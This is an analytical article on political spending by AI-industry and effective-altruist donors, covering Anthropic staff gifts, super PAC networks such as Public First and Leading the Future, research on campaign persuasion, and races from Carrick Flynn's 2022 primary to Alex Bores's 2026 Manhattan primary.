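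Super PAC gifts far exceed all of this. Anthropic's staff, including its chief executive, gave $5.29 million to the committees and campaigns that Transformer follows, and seven people gave 78% of it through super PACs. One of them, the researcher Daniel Ziegler, gave $790,000 to a committee supporting Bores. That is three times what Bores's campaign received from all 47 of its Anthropic donors, including Ziegler. At Google DeepMind, one engineer, Kate Woolverton, gave $250,000 of the about $320,000 that staff gave to federal races.

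Although uncapped donations concentrate influence in a handful of people, the dozens of well-paid people who make capped donations still matter to candidates. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for SecureAI, told Transformer that campaigns prefer money they control, because an outside group's mistake can hurt the candidate it is meant to help.

### How the Bull Moose Project reaches $43 billion

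The Bull Moose Project's total of $43.7 billion combines $37.8 billion in commitments with $5.9 billion that it says the network has already "deployed". About 86% of that is money nobody has yet given.

The $37.8 billion matches an estimate in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, which used Anthropic's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion and Forbes' estimate that each of seven co-founders owned about 1.8% of the company. Eighty per cent of one stake is $5.47 billion, which Transformer rounded down to $5.4 billion before multiplying by seven. Without the rounding, the total would be $38.3 billion. The Bull Moose Project's figure reflects the same rounding, so it probably came from Transformer or from a source they share.

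Its estimate therefore rises with Anthropic's share price. The same pledges were worth $112 billion at the November offering price, so the method now gives about $118 billion, even if the founders have donated nothing more. The pledges are also revocable and meant for charity, so calling them a "political and philanthropic machine" treats promised donations that might pay for mosquito nets as campaign funds.

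The money already given includes $3.9 billion in grants from Coefficient Giving, according to the Bull Moose Project. That figure seems too low, since Pollard reports a total more than twice as large.

Political gifts make up $611 million, or 1.4%, of the headline figure. The group attributes $135 million of this to Moskovitz, all of it given to Democrats. Most of the rest must come from the other donors it counts, including Reid Hoffman and Reed Hastings, whose place in an effective altruist network is doubtful. A narrower list of donors would cut the total sharply. In a single election cycle, Musk gave almost half as much as the $611 million total.

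The large donors of 2016 to 2024 leaned heavily towards the Democrats. If 99.8% of their money went to Democrats, Republicans received only about $1.2 million. The count must have left out Ryan Salame of FTX, but even if all of his roughly $20 million went to Republicans, including it would lower the Democratic share only to about 97%.

That description fits 2026 less well. Defending Our Values spent $7.9 million, about 30% of what Public First's super PACs spent, and supported only Republican candidates. Some of this spending may have come after the Bull Moose Project finished counting.

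### The money still to come

Alexander Berger, who heads Coefficient Giving, told Semafor that he expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends (interview described in Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). He called this a projection and said it depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public. Anthropic did so in November.

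Most of that money cannot legally go to campaigns, but a small fraction would greatly change them. If donors spent an additional sum equal to 1% of $40 billion on politics each year, that would be $800 million per two-year cycle, ten times what all AI super PACs spent on congressional races in 2026. By the Bull Moose Project's figures, Moskovitz's political gifts equal about 3.5% of Coefficient's grants. At that rate, the total would be $2.8 billion per cycle. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, because nobody knows whether Anthropic's staff will share Moskovitz's interest in elections.

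The co-founders' pledge leaves them a great deal of money for politics. If 80% of their equity was worth $112 billion, the 20% they kept was worth $28 billion before tax. One per cent of that is $280 million, close to what Musk gave in 2024. Because of restrictions on selling shares, 2028 is the first presidential election in which they or their employees could spend this much.

Donors may give less than expected. David Callahan of *Inside Philanthropy* told Transformer that very rich people often give modestly at first because they are busy. Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of effective altruism, said that members' values can drift. Transformer noted that when the movement last came into a fortune, Bankman-Fried spent some of it on private jets and a penthouse. A fall in AI share prices would reduce the value of every pledge. But some members already give as much as they can. One AI-safety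 researcher reported donating $129,000 in 2025, more than that year's income, to Bores, Wiener and similar political causes.

Having more rich donors would not necessarily make funding decisions more independent. In October 2025 Coefficient Giving acknowledged that it held "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and asked other funders to correct its blind spots. It also invites people who give more than $250,000 a year to put money into funds that its staff manage. If Anthropic's new millionaires accept, there will be more donors, but the same grantmakers will choose where much of the money goes.

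## Whether the money decided races in 2022 and 2024

Political scientists have found that campaign spending usually moves very few votes in general elections, but they know much less about its effect in primaries, where effective altruists have spent most heavily to elect particular candidates.

### What campaign money buys

The best evidence comes from field experiments, in which a campaign picks at random which voters to contact and researchers compare how the two groups vote. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 such experiments with nine new ones they ran with a national canvassing organisation. The average effect on which candidate people chose was zero. Their best guess from the earlier experiments was that a campaign's mail, calls, visits or advertisements in the last two months persuade about one voter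 in 800. The highest rate they thought the evidence could support was one in 175.

They explain this mainly by party loyalty. By the autumn, most voters know which party each candidate belongs to and have heard the arguments they are likely to remember. Contact months before the election changed some minds, but the effect faded before the vote. Campaigns did better in the rare cases where the opposing candidate held an unusually unpopular position and the campaign worked hard to find voters who would object to it. However, the experiments measure the effect of an extra leaflet or visit, not what would happen if one side stopped campaigning, and only two of the 29 estimates for the last two months concern television.

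Seeing 21 more Democratic than Republican television advertisements during a presidential campaign raised the Democratic vote share by about 0.3 percentage points, according to the research reviewed in *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025). About 140 political advertisements on Facebook or Instagram had almost no effect. A television advertisement in a race for Congress or governor moves two to four times as many votes as one in a presidential race, probably because voters know less about the candidates.

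Money should have even more effect in primaries, because voters can't choose by party label. Outside groups also face less competition there. The parties' main super PACs could match them but rarely spend much in primaries, according to Axios' *How AI, crypto and AIPAC are ending political careers* (2026). Kalla and Broockman found more persuasion in primaries, an average of 4.5 points. But that average comes from only seven estimates, none of them for television, and its margin of error runs from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 10.4. The largest estimate, for in-person visits by the candidate, was 42 points, with a range from 5 to 80.

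Bird and Peress (2025), in *Estimating the persuasive effects of advertising in presidential primary elections*, studied television advertising using polls of more than 800,000 people between 2000 and 2016. Comparing places with many and few advertisements would mislead, because candidates choose where to advertise. Advertising would look useless if they spent most where they were weak, and powerful if they spent most where they were strong. Bird and Peress therefore looked at people who saw the advertisements by accident. Television stations broadcast across state lines, so an advertisement aimed at a state about to vote also reaches viewers in neighbouring states whose primaries are weeks away.

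They found that advertising raised the advertiser's vote share by about as much as other researchers had found in general elections, which counts against the view that money has much more effect in primaries. Attacks worked better than positive advertisements, but only candidates who were polling well lost support when attacked. Weaker candidates typically gained, apparently because an attack made them look like serious contenders. However, presidential candidates are much better known than House candidates, so advertising might change more votes in a House primary.

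Few researchers have studied super PACs themselves, although these groups sometimes outspend both candidates in a congressional race (Goodliffe and Herrnson, *The Impact of Organizational Characteristics on Super PAC Spending in Congressional Elections*). In *The Equilibrium Effects of Campaign Finance Deregulation on US Elections*, Cox (2024) modelled how voters, candidates and committees behaved in the House elections of 2010 to 2018, then simulated those elections without super PACs. In the simulation, Republicans won about six or seven fewer of the 325 seats studied in each election. Little else changed, mostly because the two sides' super PACs had been cancelling each other out.

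Cox also estimated that if only Republicans lost their super PACs, their vote share would fall by about another percentage point, so candidates have some reason to fear an opponent whose spending they cannot match. In Democratic primaries, however, super PAC spending was only about a tenth as effective as the candidate's own, and the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

A donor's win rate is a poor guide to the donor's influence. Someone who backs ten candidates who were going to win anyway can claim ten victories without having changed a vote, and such candidates are easy to find because House incumbents rarely lose primaries. A loss also proves little, since the candidate might have done even worse without the money. Citizens Union (2025), a New York civic group, reported that outside groups spent a record $46 million on that year's city primaries and failed to elect their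 preferred candidates in most of the competitive races. Those results don't show how much closer the money brought those candidates to winning. Measuring that requires a counterfactual, an estimate of how the same candidates would have done if the donor had stayed out.

### Carrick Flynn in Oregon

Nine Democrats, including Flynn, ran in the May 2022 primary for Oregon's new 6th district, which the state gained after the 2020 census. Flynn grew up poor in Vernonia, a small town in northwestern Oregon, and was homeless for a time after a flood destroyed his family's home. He attended the University of Oregon on a scholarship, then went to Yale Law School, did human rights work abroad and researched AI and pandemics. He had helped write a pandemic prevention plan that made it into a White House proposal, but Congress dropped it from the infrastructure bill in 2021. He said that was a key reason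 he ran.

VanderHart (2022) reported in *What does a crypto tycoon want with Oregon’s new congressional district?* that Flynn said he had never spoken to Sam Bankman-Fried, though the two had friends and colleagues in common. Flynn's wife had worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism during Bankman-Fried's brief time there. Bankman-Fried's brother Gabe ran Guarding Against Pandemics, a group that endorsed Flynn. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who had been Flynn's boss at Oxford, was awarding biosecurity grants at Open Philanthropy. In February 2022 he urged readers of the effective altruism forum to give Flynn the legal maximum, then $5,800 for the primary and general election together. He wrote that they should give if they thought a Flynn victory would do more good than $50 million of donations, and he thought it easily would because Congress spends trillions. By late April Flynn's campaign had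 raised $830,000, mostly from outside Oregon.

Bankman-Fried's super PAC, Protect Our Future, spent far more. By that point it had spent over $7 million on Flynn, more than all his Democratic rivals had raised between them. No other congressional candidate in the country had attracted half as much outside money. Bankman-Fried had explained his interest in such races on a podcast, saying "the amounts spent in primaries are small." The committee eventually spent $10.5 million supporting Flynn and nearly $940,000 opposing Andrea Salinas, a state representative. According to *Protect Our Future PAC*, this was the only race in which the committee had attacked a Democrat by late July.

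The many advertisements on television, on radio and in the mail presented Flynn as a friend to seniors and a creator of jobs. In one, the mayor of Tualatin praised Flynn's economic plans, though the mayor told *The Oregonian* that he had never met Flynn in person. Pandemic prevention was the reason for the spending, but Flynn's own website listed it below jobs and health care.

Flynn's rivals at first complained mostly quietly, though one, the engineer Matt West, filed an election complaint in March, alleging that Flynn had given Protect Our Future special access to campaign footage. Flynn's campaign denied this. His rivals objected more forcefully on 11 April, when they learned that House Majority PAC, a super PAC close to the Democratic leadership in Congress, was spending about $1 million on him. The PAC did not usually take sides in primaries. Six of the other candidates condemned the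 decision in a joint statement, and Senator Jeff Merkley called it "flat-out wrong". The Congressional Hispanic Caucus's political arm objected that the party was opposing a strong Latina candidate. Many suspected that Democratic leaders had backed Flynn in return for a share of Bankman-Fried's fortune, but VanderHart found no evidence of a deal in the filings then available. House Majority PAC said only that supporting Flynn was a step towards a Democratic majority.

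Salinas won with 36% of the vote, and Flynn came second with 18%, according to a reader's comment on *EA-Aligned Political Activity in a US Congressional Primary*, a forum post about another of Protect Our Future's races. The committee spent about $580,000 for each percentage point Flynn won. If 70,000 people voted in the Democratic primary, which is plausible for a district of this size, he received about 12,600 votes, and the committee spent about $830 on each. The figure would be about $970 with 60,000 voters and $730 with 80,000. Adding the money spent attacking Salinas, House Majority PAC's money and what Flynn's campaign had raised by April brings the total to about $13.3 million, or $1,050 a vote with 70,000 voters.

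These averages understate what each extra vote cost, because Flynn would have won some votes without the super PAC. If he would have won 4% as a little-known newcomer in a field of nine, the $10.5 million bought him 14 points, or 9,800 votes at about $1,070 each. That would be a very large effect compared with those found in persuasion research, and he still finished 18 points behind. The 4% is a guess, but under any reasonable guess, the money probably raised Flynn's vote share a lot and did not come close to electing him.

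The spending may also have put some voters off. One commenter on the forum post argued that Flynn would clearly have won more votes if the press had not presented him as the candidate of ill-intentioned corporate money. Another thought Flynn lost mainly because Salinas was a better candidate. She was a popular progressive with local party support, already represented part of the district, and had helped draw its boundaries. Flynn had not lived there for years and had never run a campaign.

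Both explanations could be right, but they lead to different advice for donors. If voters preferred Salinas, Bankman-Fried could not have won the seat with any amount he was likely to spend. If they were reacting against the money, a smaller campaign that explained itself might have done better. The other candidates, at least, objected more forcefully to the party's $1 million than most of them had to Bankman-Fried's $7 million.

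The attack on Salinas probably didn't help either. Advertisements called her a lobbyist for a company accused of driving up drug prices, a claim that another commenter said many effective altruists had come to regard as very misleading. Under the outcome test, a misleading attack would have been the clearest kind of distortion if it had worked.

### Protect Our Future's other races

Protect Our Future had spent $21.3 million by 21 July 2022, more than half of it in Oregon. It spent the remaining $9.9 million on other Democratic primaries for House seats, often on candidates with better prospects than Flynn. By late April it had spent nearly $2 million on Lucy McBath, a sitting member of Congress from Georgia, and nearly $1 million on Jasmine Crockett, a Texas state representative. Both won, as did Robert Garcia in California and Valerie Foushee in North Carolina. By the end of the year the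 committee had backed 27 candidates, most of whom won their primaries.

That record is better evidence of how the committee chose candidates than of what its money did. Many of those it backed were incumbents, or established local politicians running in safe Democratic seats. Donors who want allies in Congress have good reason to back likely winners, but the more likely a candidate is to win, the less the donor's money can have contributed. The committee spent by far the most on Flynn, who lost, in its clearest attempt to make somebody a contender.

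Foushee's race gives a better idea of what the money could do for a strong candidate. She was a state senator running for the open seat in North Carolina's 4th district, and her main opponent was Nida Allam, a Durham County commissioner. Protect Our Future spent about $1 million on Foushee, a tenth of what it spent on Flynn, and she won. Forecasters gave her a better than 99% chance of winning the general election, so the primary effectively decided the seat.

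Foushee's 2022 primary was the most expensive congressional primary in North Carolina's history, according to INDY Week's *Tracking Outside Spending in the 4th Congressional District Primary*. The super PAC of the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC also spent heavily on Foushee, so it is impossible to isolate the effect of Bankman-Fried's money. The comparison with Oregon fits the idea that advertising helps most when a candidate already has local support, but such a candidate may also win without any help.

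*EA-Aligned Political Activity in a US Congressional Primary* is an anonymous critique of this campaign, written in October 2022, shortly before FTX collapsed, by an effective altruist who worked in North Carolina politics. The writer had discussed the race with about 20 people, roughly half of them political professionals. In nearly every conversation about the spending, people suspected to some degree that it served Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business, and few if any took the stated interest in pandemics seriously. The writer believed this interest was sincere, but thought the committee had given voters little reason to believe it. As far as the writer could tell, the committee didn't explain its endorsement until journalists asked. It never said why Foushee would do more than her rivals to prevent pandemics, and the advertisements the writer saw didn't mention pandemics.

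The writer proposed that groups like Protect Our Future should:

- publish the criteria by which they judge candidates, as the National Rifle Association and the League of Conservation Voters do when they grade legislators
- give a specific reason for supporting each candidate
- say more about where their money comes from.

The writer admitted that these changes might lose votes, because an advertisement about pandemics would probably persuade fewer people than one about Foushee's life. Some readers agreed with the proposals, but one warned that candidates could game a published list of criteria, and another that it might turn pandemic prevention into a factional issue. The evidence is thin, since the writer had voted for Allam, belonged to a group that endorsed her and relied on casual conversations. But the central complaint about the advertisements is hard to dismiss, because if donors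 spend $1 million out of concern about pandemics and never mention them to voters, a victory doesn't show that voters shared that concern.

In 2026, Allam again challenged Foushee, who was by then the incumbent. By an early count, outside groups had spent more than $1 million on the race, nearly all of it supporting Allam, INDY Week reported. This time it was Foushee who complained, in an advertisement, about out-of-state money and billionaires.

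### Future Forward and the presidential race

Dustin Moskovitz's political donations in 2024 went mainly to the presidential race. Much of his $51 million in disclosed gifts went to Future Forward, a super PAC he had helped fund in 2020, which became the largest outside group supporting Joe Biden and then Kamala Harris. Donald Trump beat Harris in all seven battleground states and won the national vote by about 1.5 points.

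Advertising may have helped Harris even though she lost. Between 2020 and 2024 the margin between the parties moved about six points towards Trump nationally, but only about three and a half points on average in the battleground states, where both campaigns concentrated their advertising. Her side's advertising could explain the smaller shift, but so could campaign visits, canvassing and local news coverage. Harris would have won the election if she had carried Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin, which she lost by about 230,000 votes in total, so a somewhat larger effect could have changed the result.

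Future Forward was also better placed than most groups to spend its money effectively, because it tested large numbers of advertisements on voters before broadcasting them. Experiments that Democratic campaigns ran through the technology company Swayable in 2018 and 2020 suggest that such testing is worthwhile. Advertisements were commonly 50% more or 50% less persuasive than average, and neither academic theories nor consultants' rules of thumb reliably predicted which ones would work better. The six corrections listed in *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* did not overturn the researchers' conclusions. If they are right, rich campaigns have a double advantage, since they can afford both the testing and the airtime.

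Moskovitz's own effect must have been small. Harris's campaign and its allies spent well over $1 billion, so his gifts made up less than 5% of the spending on her side. Each advertisement also moves fewer votes in a presidential race than in any other. He gave to a race that many other rich people were funding, and he would probably have had more influence on who won if he had spent the same sum on a few House primaries. Critics who credit Elon Musk's $291 million with Trump's victory also need an estimate of what would have happened without it.

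### How Fairshake spent in 2024

The cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, had raised $202.9 million by August 2024, according to *Big Crypto, Big Spending* (Claypool 2024), a report for Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposes corporate election spending. More than half came directly from companies, chiefly the exchange Coinbase and the payments firm Ripple. Another $44 million came from the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, who later became major funders of Leading the Future.

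Fairshake worked in both parties, through its affiliates Protect Progress for Democrats and Defend American Jobs for Republicans. As in the campaign against Katie Porter, its advertisements did not mention crypto. The $2 million it spent against Representative Jamaal Bowman in New York paid for attacks on unrelated subjects, and its $3 million campaign for Jim Justice, a Republican running for the Senate in West Virginia, did not mention crypto either. Voters learned nothing about the industry's aims from these advertisements, but politicians understood them well. Balaji Srinivasan, a former Coinbase executive, wrote on X that "Attacking crypto means risking your seat."

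Claypool thinks the money worked as a threat even before Fairshake spent it. The crypto industry pledged to spend on Montana's Senate race without saying which side it would support. Senator Jon Tester, a Democrat who had been sceptical of crypto, then voted for legislation the industry wanted, and by late August Fairshake had announced no further plans for Montana. Tester may have had other reasons for his vote, but a fund that could support or attack either party gave candidates a reason not to oppose the industry.

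By August 2024, Fairshake's side had won 36 of the 42 primaries in which crypto super PACs had intervened, or 86%. A donor could expect about the same win rate, without changing any votes, by backing candidates who each had about an 85% chance of winning. Fairshake was also sometimes a minor participant, as in Jamaal Bowman's losing primary, where AIPAC's super PAC spent several times as much against him as Fairshake did.

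For the general election, Fairshake promised $25 million to 18 House candidates, nine from each party, and $18 million to three Senate races. It backed the Democrats Ruben Gallego in Arizona and Elissa Slotkin in Michigan with $3 million each. The other $12 million was to help Bernie Moreno, a Republican with a background in blockchain businesses, defeat Sherrod Brown in Ohio. Brown chaired the Senate Banking Committee and was one of the crypto industry's best-known critics. The investor Ron Conway, a large Democratic donor who had worked with Fairshake, broke with it over the decision to oppose Brown. A year later he gave to Leading the Future's network, which he also came to regret.

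Ohio's Senate race is the strongest case from 2024 for the claim that a single industry's money decided a race. Fairshake spent about $40 million there, and Moreno won by less than four points. Advertising also moves more votes in Senate races than in presidential ones. But Trump carried Ohio by about 11 points, so Brown did much better than his party's presidential candidate. Fairshake did not spend against Tester, who lost in Montana on the same day by about seven points. Montana is more Republican than Ohio, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that a Democratic senator in a state Trump won easily could lose even when Fairshake didn't spend against him. Fairshake's money may have made the difference in Ohio, but nobody can show that it did.

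Politicians and donors did not wait for proof that the money had decided races. Fairshake's spokesman, Josh Vlasto, later helped run Leading the Future, which announced a very large sum early and set up separate arms for Democrats and Republicans. Public First, which formed to oppose it, also created a super PAC for each party. Both groups were copying Fairshake's method, whose record was less certain than its reputation suggested, and in 2026 about half of Fairshake's own spending backed losing candidates. They also lacked an advantage Fairshake had in 2024, when no well-funded group was spending on the other side. Cox estimates that outside money has the most effect when it is unopposed, and the two AI networks were about to spend against each other.

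## Whether the money decided races in 2026

In 2026 the AI networks put most of their money into primaries, where advertising should be most likely to affect the result. The Manhattan primary involving Alex Bores received the largest share, and it also has the fullest record of what donors expected their money to do.

### The appeal for Alex Bores

New York's 12th district, in midtown and upper Manhattan, is so Democratic that the winner of the Democratic primary goes to Congress. Its long-serving representative, Jerry Nadler, was retiring. Bores, a 35-year-old state assemblyman, had been an engineer at the data company Palantir, which he says he left over its work on immigration enforcement. He was best known for the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which makes AI companies report safety incidents and publish information on their safeguards, according to the public radio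 station WYSU (2026). The act covers "catastrophic" risks that could injure more than 50 people (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *OpenAI’s backers spent $7.6 million to destroy a state legislator*). Leading the Future opposed the original bill but accepted the modified version that became law. It still made Bores its first target, according to NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*.

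On 20 October 2025, the day Bores announced his campaign, Eric Neyman published an appeal asking people worried about AI to give him up to $7,000, preferably that day. Neyman, whose analysis also influenced Jeff Kaufman, thought Bores had a 20% chance of winning. He gave Micah Lasher 50–60%, because Lasher had worked for both Nadler and Governor Kathy Hochul. He then estimated how much an extra dollar would improve Bores's chances:

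1. About 90,000 people would vote, and there was a 1.6% chance that Bores would lose by fewer than 1,000 votes.
2. An extra vote would cost about $300, three times what Neyman assumes in a quieter primary. So $300,000 would buy 1,000 votes and raise Bores's chances by 1.6 percentage points, or about $190,000 a point.
3. Early money also wins endorsements and discourages rivals. Neyman counted money given in 2025 as worth twice as much as later money, and launch-day money as worth two and a half times as much, because campaigns announce their first-day totals. That cut the price of a point to about $75,000 on launch day.
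4. A strong start might provoke the AI industry's super PAC into spending more, so he raised the price to $85,000.

Neyman thought there was a 50% chance that the figure was between $40,000 and $170,000. He also estimated the value of the seat. Bores might be the only member of Congress to make AI safety his top priority, and could direct money through spending bills, amend AI legislation or sponsor a major safety law. Neyman guessed that electing him would cut the risk of existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably final, by about 1 in 5,000.

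Nobody can check that last number, and Neyman, who had no good source for the price of a vote, told readers not to trust his estimates very much. One critic also worried that Bores might not support tougher limits later, because he had praised a California safety law as a way to win the AI race.

Half of each $7,000 donation was meant for the general election and would be refunded if Bores lost the primary, as Neyman thought likely. He saw this as an advantage, since the money would already have made the campaign look strong. In April 2026, after the last quarterly reporting deadline before the primary, he cut his recommended gift to $3,500. Politicians who took the early totals as a sign of support in Manhattan would have been partly misled, because some of the money came from AI researchers elsewhere and was likely to be refunded.

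Bores's campaign looked strong. Quiver Quantitative's *Fundraising in New York's 12th Congressional District* reports that he raised $2.24 million in one quarter, apparently his first, since he had spent little of it. Jack Schlossberg, a member of the Kennedy family, raised $1.12 million, and Lasher raised $672,000. About 320 people giving the maximum could have supplied Bores's total.

### What the networks spent in Manhattan

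Leading the Future attacked before Public First defended. Its Democratic arm, Think Big, had already spent $1.1 million against Bores when Public First's Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy PAC, entered the race in February, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Later counts by Transformer and by Brown and colleagues show how the two totals grew:

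| Date in 2026 | Think Big, against Bores | Jobs and Democracy PAC, for Bores |
|---|---|---|
| 19 February | $1.1 million | $0.45 million |
| 4 June | $4.17 million | $3.01 million |
| 17 June | $7.6 million | Over $6 million |
| Final | $8.15 million | $13.2 million |

Sources disagree on the final figures. Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending at $21.3 million, while Stan's figures, $8.1 million against Bores and about $15 million for him, total about $23 million. The whole difference is in the estimates of Public First's spending. Citation Needed's *Public First* tracker, built on FEC filings, attributes $13.2 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC. Adding Think Big's $8.15 million gives $21.35 million, which agrees with Sledge's separate analysis of FEC records.

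The $15 million figure may count some purchases twice, because committees report them within a day or two and again in their regular reports. Or it may include the $1.84 million that Dream NYC, a small allied super PAC, spent on Bores. Adding that to $13.2 million gives almost exactly $15 million. The lower total is better supported, though the difference is too small to affect any conclusion about the race.

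Timing probably mattered more. Jobs and Democracy PAC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) lists a running total of $3.9 million for the race on 9 June, two weeks before the vote. The committee spent about $9.3 million, or 70% of its total, after that. By Neyman's reasoning, this late money was worth much less than early money because endorsers had mostly made up their minds and it could only buy advertising.

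Other outside groups also supported Bores. Staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street funded Dream NYC, which had raised $1.15 million in 2026 by 3 June (Dream NYC, *FEC Form 3X*, 2026). Chris Larsen's committee, You Can Push Back, had spent $1.9 million by early June. By primary day, groups supporting Bores had spent $19.4 million (Nguyen, *Why corporate AI super PACs spent $27 million on a local election*, 2026). WYSU later put AI and tech spending on both sides at more than $29 million.

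These totals exclude the $10 million Michael Bloomberg gave to support Lasher (Fortune, 2026). If all of it was spent, Bores faced about $18 million of outside money and had about $19 million supporting him. Together, that is $37.5 million, or more than $400 for every person Neyman expected to vote.

Lasher won and Bores came second. The cost of a vote must have been far above Neyman's estimate by then. At $300 a vote, $19.4 million would have produced about 65,000 votes, nearly three-quarters of the turnout he expected, and even at $600 it would have produced about 32,000. Advertising of this kind has steeply diminishing returns, especially when the other side is also advertising.

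Before any of the networks' money arrived, Neyman guessed that Lasher would get about 35% of the vote and Bores about 25%. They finished in that order. This is the best available evidence that the money did not determine who won, although it is only one person's forecast, made before Schlossberg entered the race. The money may still have helped Bores, who had polled in single digits before Leading the Future's attacks. The attacks, the reply to them or the publicity around both may have lifted him into second place.

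How much the result mattered for AI policy depends on what the donors wanted from the seat. Lasher had supported the RAISE Act and, according to Stan, campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future's $8.15 million helped to elect another supporter of the law it had opposed. Brad Carson of Public First was comfortable with either man. But Neyman valued Bores as a member who would spend his time and political favours on AI, and thought a colleague who only voted the right way would be a poor substitute. If he was right, Leading the Future still gained something by helping to defeat Bores.

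### Other races that test the claim

AI-safety money is more likely to have decided Valerie Foushee's primary in North Carolina. She again faced Nida Allam, whom nearly all the early outside money supported. Jobs and Democracy PAC spent $1.6 million supporting Foushee, more than it spent on anyone except Bores, and she won. As an incumbent, she might have won without it. But few incumbents face a well-funded opponent who has run against them before, and the safety donors' money was enough to cancel Allam's advantage in outside spending.

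Manny Rutinel, a Colorado state legislator, beat the Republican incumbent, Gabe Evans, in November. According to White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, You Can Push Back spent $977,000 supporting Rutinel in the Democratic primary, and the Public First network then spent $600,000 against Evans. Evans had won the seat in 2024 by less than one percentage point, so a modest national swing towards the Democrats would have been enough to unseat him, and the general-election money probably changed little. The primary money may have mattered more, because a national swing between the parties doesn't decide which Democrat gets the nomination.

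Scott Wiener's victory is weaker evidence that the money decided races than its prominence suggests. He wrote the California AI bill whose veto led Bores to take up the subject, and Neyman ranked donating to him just behind donating to Bores. But Wiener had represented San Francisco in the state senate for nearly ten years before Public First's $3 million arrived in the autumn, and he ran in one of the most Democratic districts in the country.

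Leading the Future made its biggest general-election bet on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Counts of its network's spending on her range from $3.2 million to $4.8 million. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) found that pro-AI groups had given her more than three times as much support as any other candidate in the country. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won, in a state that Donald Trump carried by about 18 points in 2024. But part of the money had supported Graham in a primary runoff, which she won, so the industry may still have influenced the election by helping to choose the nominee.

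In North Carolina's 1st district, Leading the Future spent $509,000 helping Laurie Buckhout win the Republican primary. Guardrails Alliance then spent $612,000 against her in the general election, and the Democratic incumbent, Don Davis, kept the seat.

*Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that the group was targeting members of both parties in competitive districts. One target, Representative Jimmy Gomez of Los Angeles, lost. His district is overwhelmingly Democratic, so a national swing against Republicans can't explain his defeat, which makes it the most interesting result for anyone who thinks this money works. But Gomez was vulnerable before any AI group took an interest in him, having beaten another Democrat by less than three points in 2022. He was also not a typical target, since Rouhandeh found that groups sceptical of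 AI had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats.

### Win rates in safe and competitive seats

After the election a spokesman for Fairshake, the crypto super PAC, said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. White calls the strategy behind such figures "back the winners". A PAC gives fairly small sums to many candidates who are almost certain to win, which rewards friendly politicians and improves its record. The crypto industry had done this before. In 2024, the advocacy group Stand With Crypto endorsed 39 candidates, of whom 32 were incumbents and 27 had at least a 90% chance of winning.

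Before counting wins, White separates races with a clear or likely favourite from competitive ones, and primaries from general elections. She also counts the money. By her count, Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost.

Fairshake's ten wins in 18 competitive races are about what one would expect if its money had no influence. If each race were a coin toss, a PAC with no influence would still pick ten or more winners about 41% of the time. Fairshake would have needed 13 wins to make luck an unlikely explanation. But 18 races are too few to rule out a moderate effect. If its money had raised each candidate's chances from 50% to 60%, the expected number of wins would have been about 11.

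Press tallies after the election gave Public First 10 winners among 17 candidates, or 59%. That sounds much worse than Fairshake's 92%, but Public First had fewer safe seats to improve its average. A network with no influence would do at least as well about 31% of the time if all 17 races were even. Its largest known efforts and some smaller ones went as follows:

| Candidate | Party | Race | Public First spending | Result |
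|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores | Democrat | New York, 12th district | $13.2 million | Lost primary |
| Valerie Foushee | Democrat | North Carolina, 4th | $1.6 million | Won primary |
| Carlos De La Cruz | Republican | Texas, 35th | $1.5 million | Lost in November |
| Rhett Marques | Republican | Alabama, 2nd | $0.96 million | Won primary, lost in November |
| Scott Singer | Republican | Florida, 25th | $0.86 million | Lost |
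| Manny Rutinel | Democrat | Colorado, 8th | $0.6 million, against his opponent | Won in November |
| Pete Ricketts | Republican | Nebraska, Senate | $0.26 million | Won primary and in November |

Measured by money, however, 71% of the network's first $23.3 million, the portion covered by Citation Needed's tracker, supported Bores, De La Cruz, Marques and Singer, who all lost. By White's standard, Public First's record was worse than Fairshake's, mainly because it spent so heavily on one underdog. Backing an underdog is the right choice for a donor who wants to change results, but it also produces the worst statistics.

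Gage names nine candidates backed by Public First whose races ended in November. All four Democrats won (Rutinel, Wiener, Brian Poindexter in Ohio and Bob Brooks in Pennsylvania), but Ricketts was the only one of the five Republicans to win. Excluding Wiener, who ran in a safe seat, four of the eight candidates won. The network spent more on several of the Republicans, so they should have done about as well as the Democrats if its money had been decisive.

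Sorting the races by difficulty takes some judgment. Marques ran in a district redrawn to favour Republicans, and a forecaster looking only at the map would have called him the favourite, but White lists the race as competitive. Analysts who rate races after the election can make almost any record look better or worse, so it is fairest to use ratings published before the vote.

The gap between safe and competitive seats is clearest in Leading the Future's record. It had backed candidates in nearly 30 races by June, and its later wins came mostly in safe seats. In New York, for example, Think Big spent $1.12 million on Representative Ritchie Torres and $290,000 on Representative Yvette Clarke, according to Citation Needed. Leading the Future lost all three competitive general elections that Gage counts: Graham's, Buckhout's and that of Aaron Flint, a Republican in Montana. Gage also credits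 the network with the victory of Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat, whose seat is not on the list of safe seats. Counting his race as competitive would make the record one win in four. His race was also one of the few in which the two networks backed opposite parties, since Public First supported Singer.

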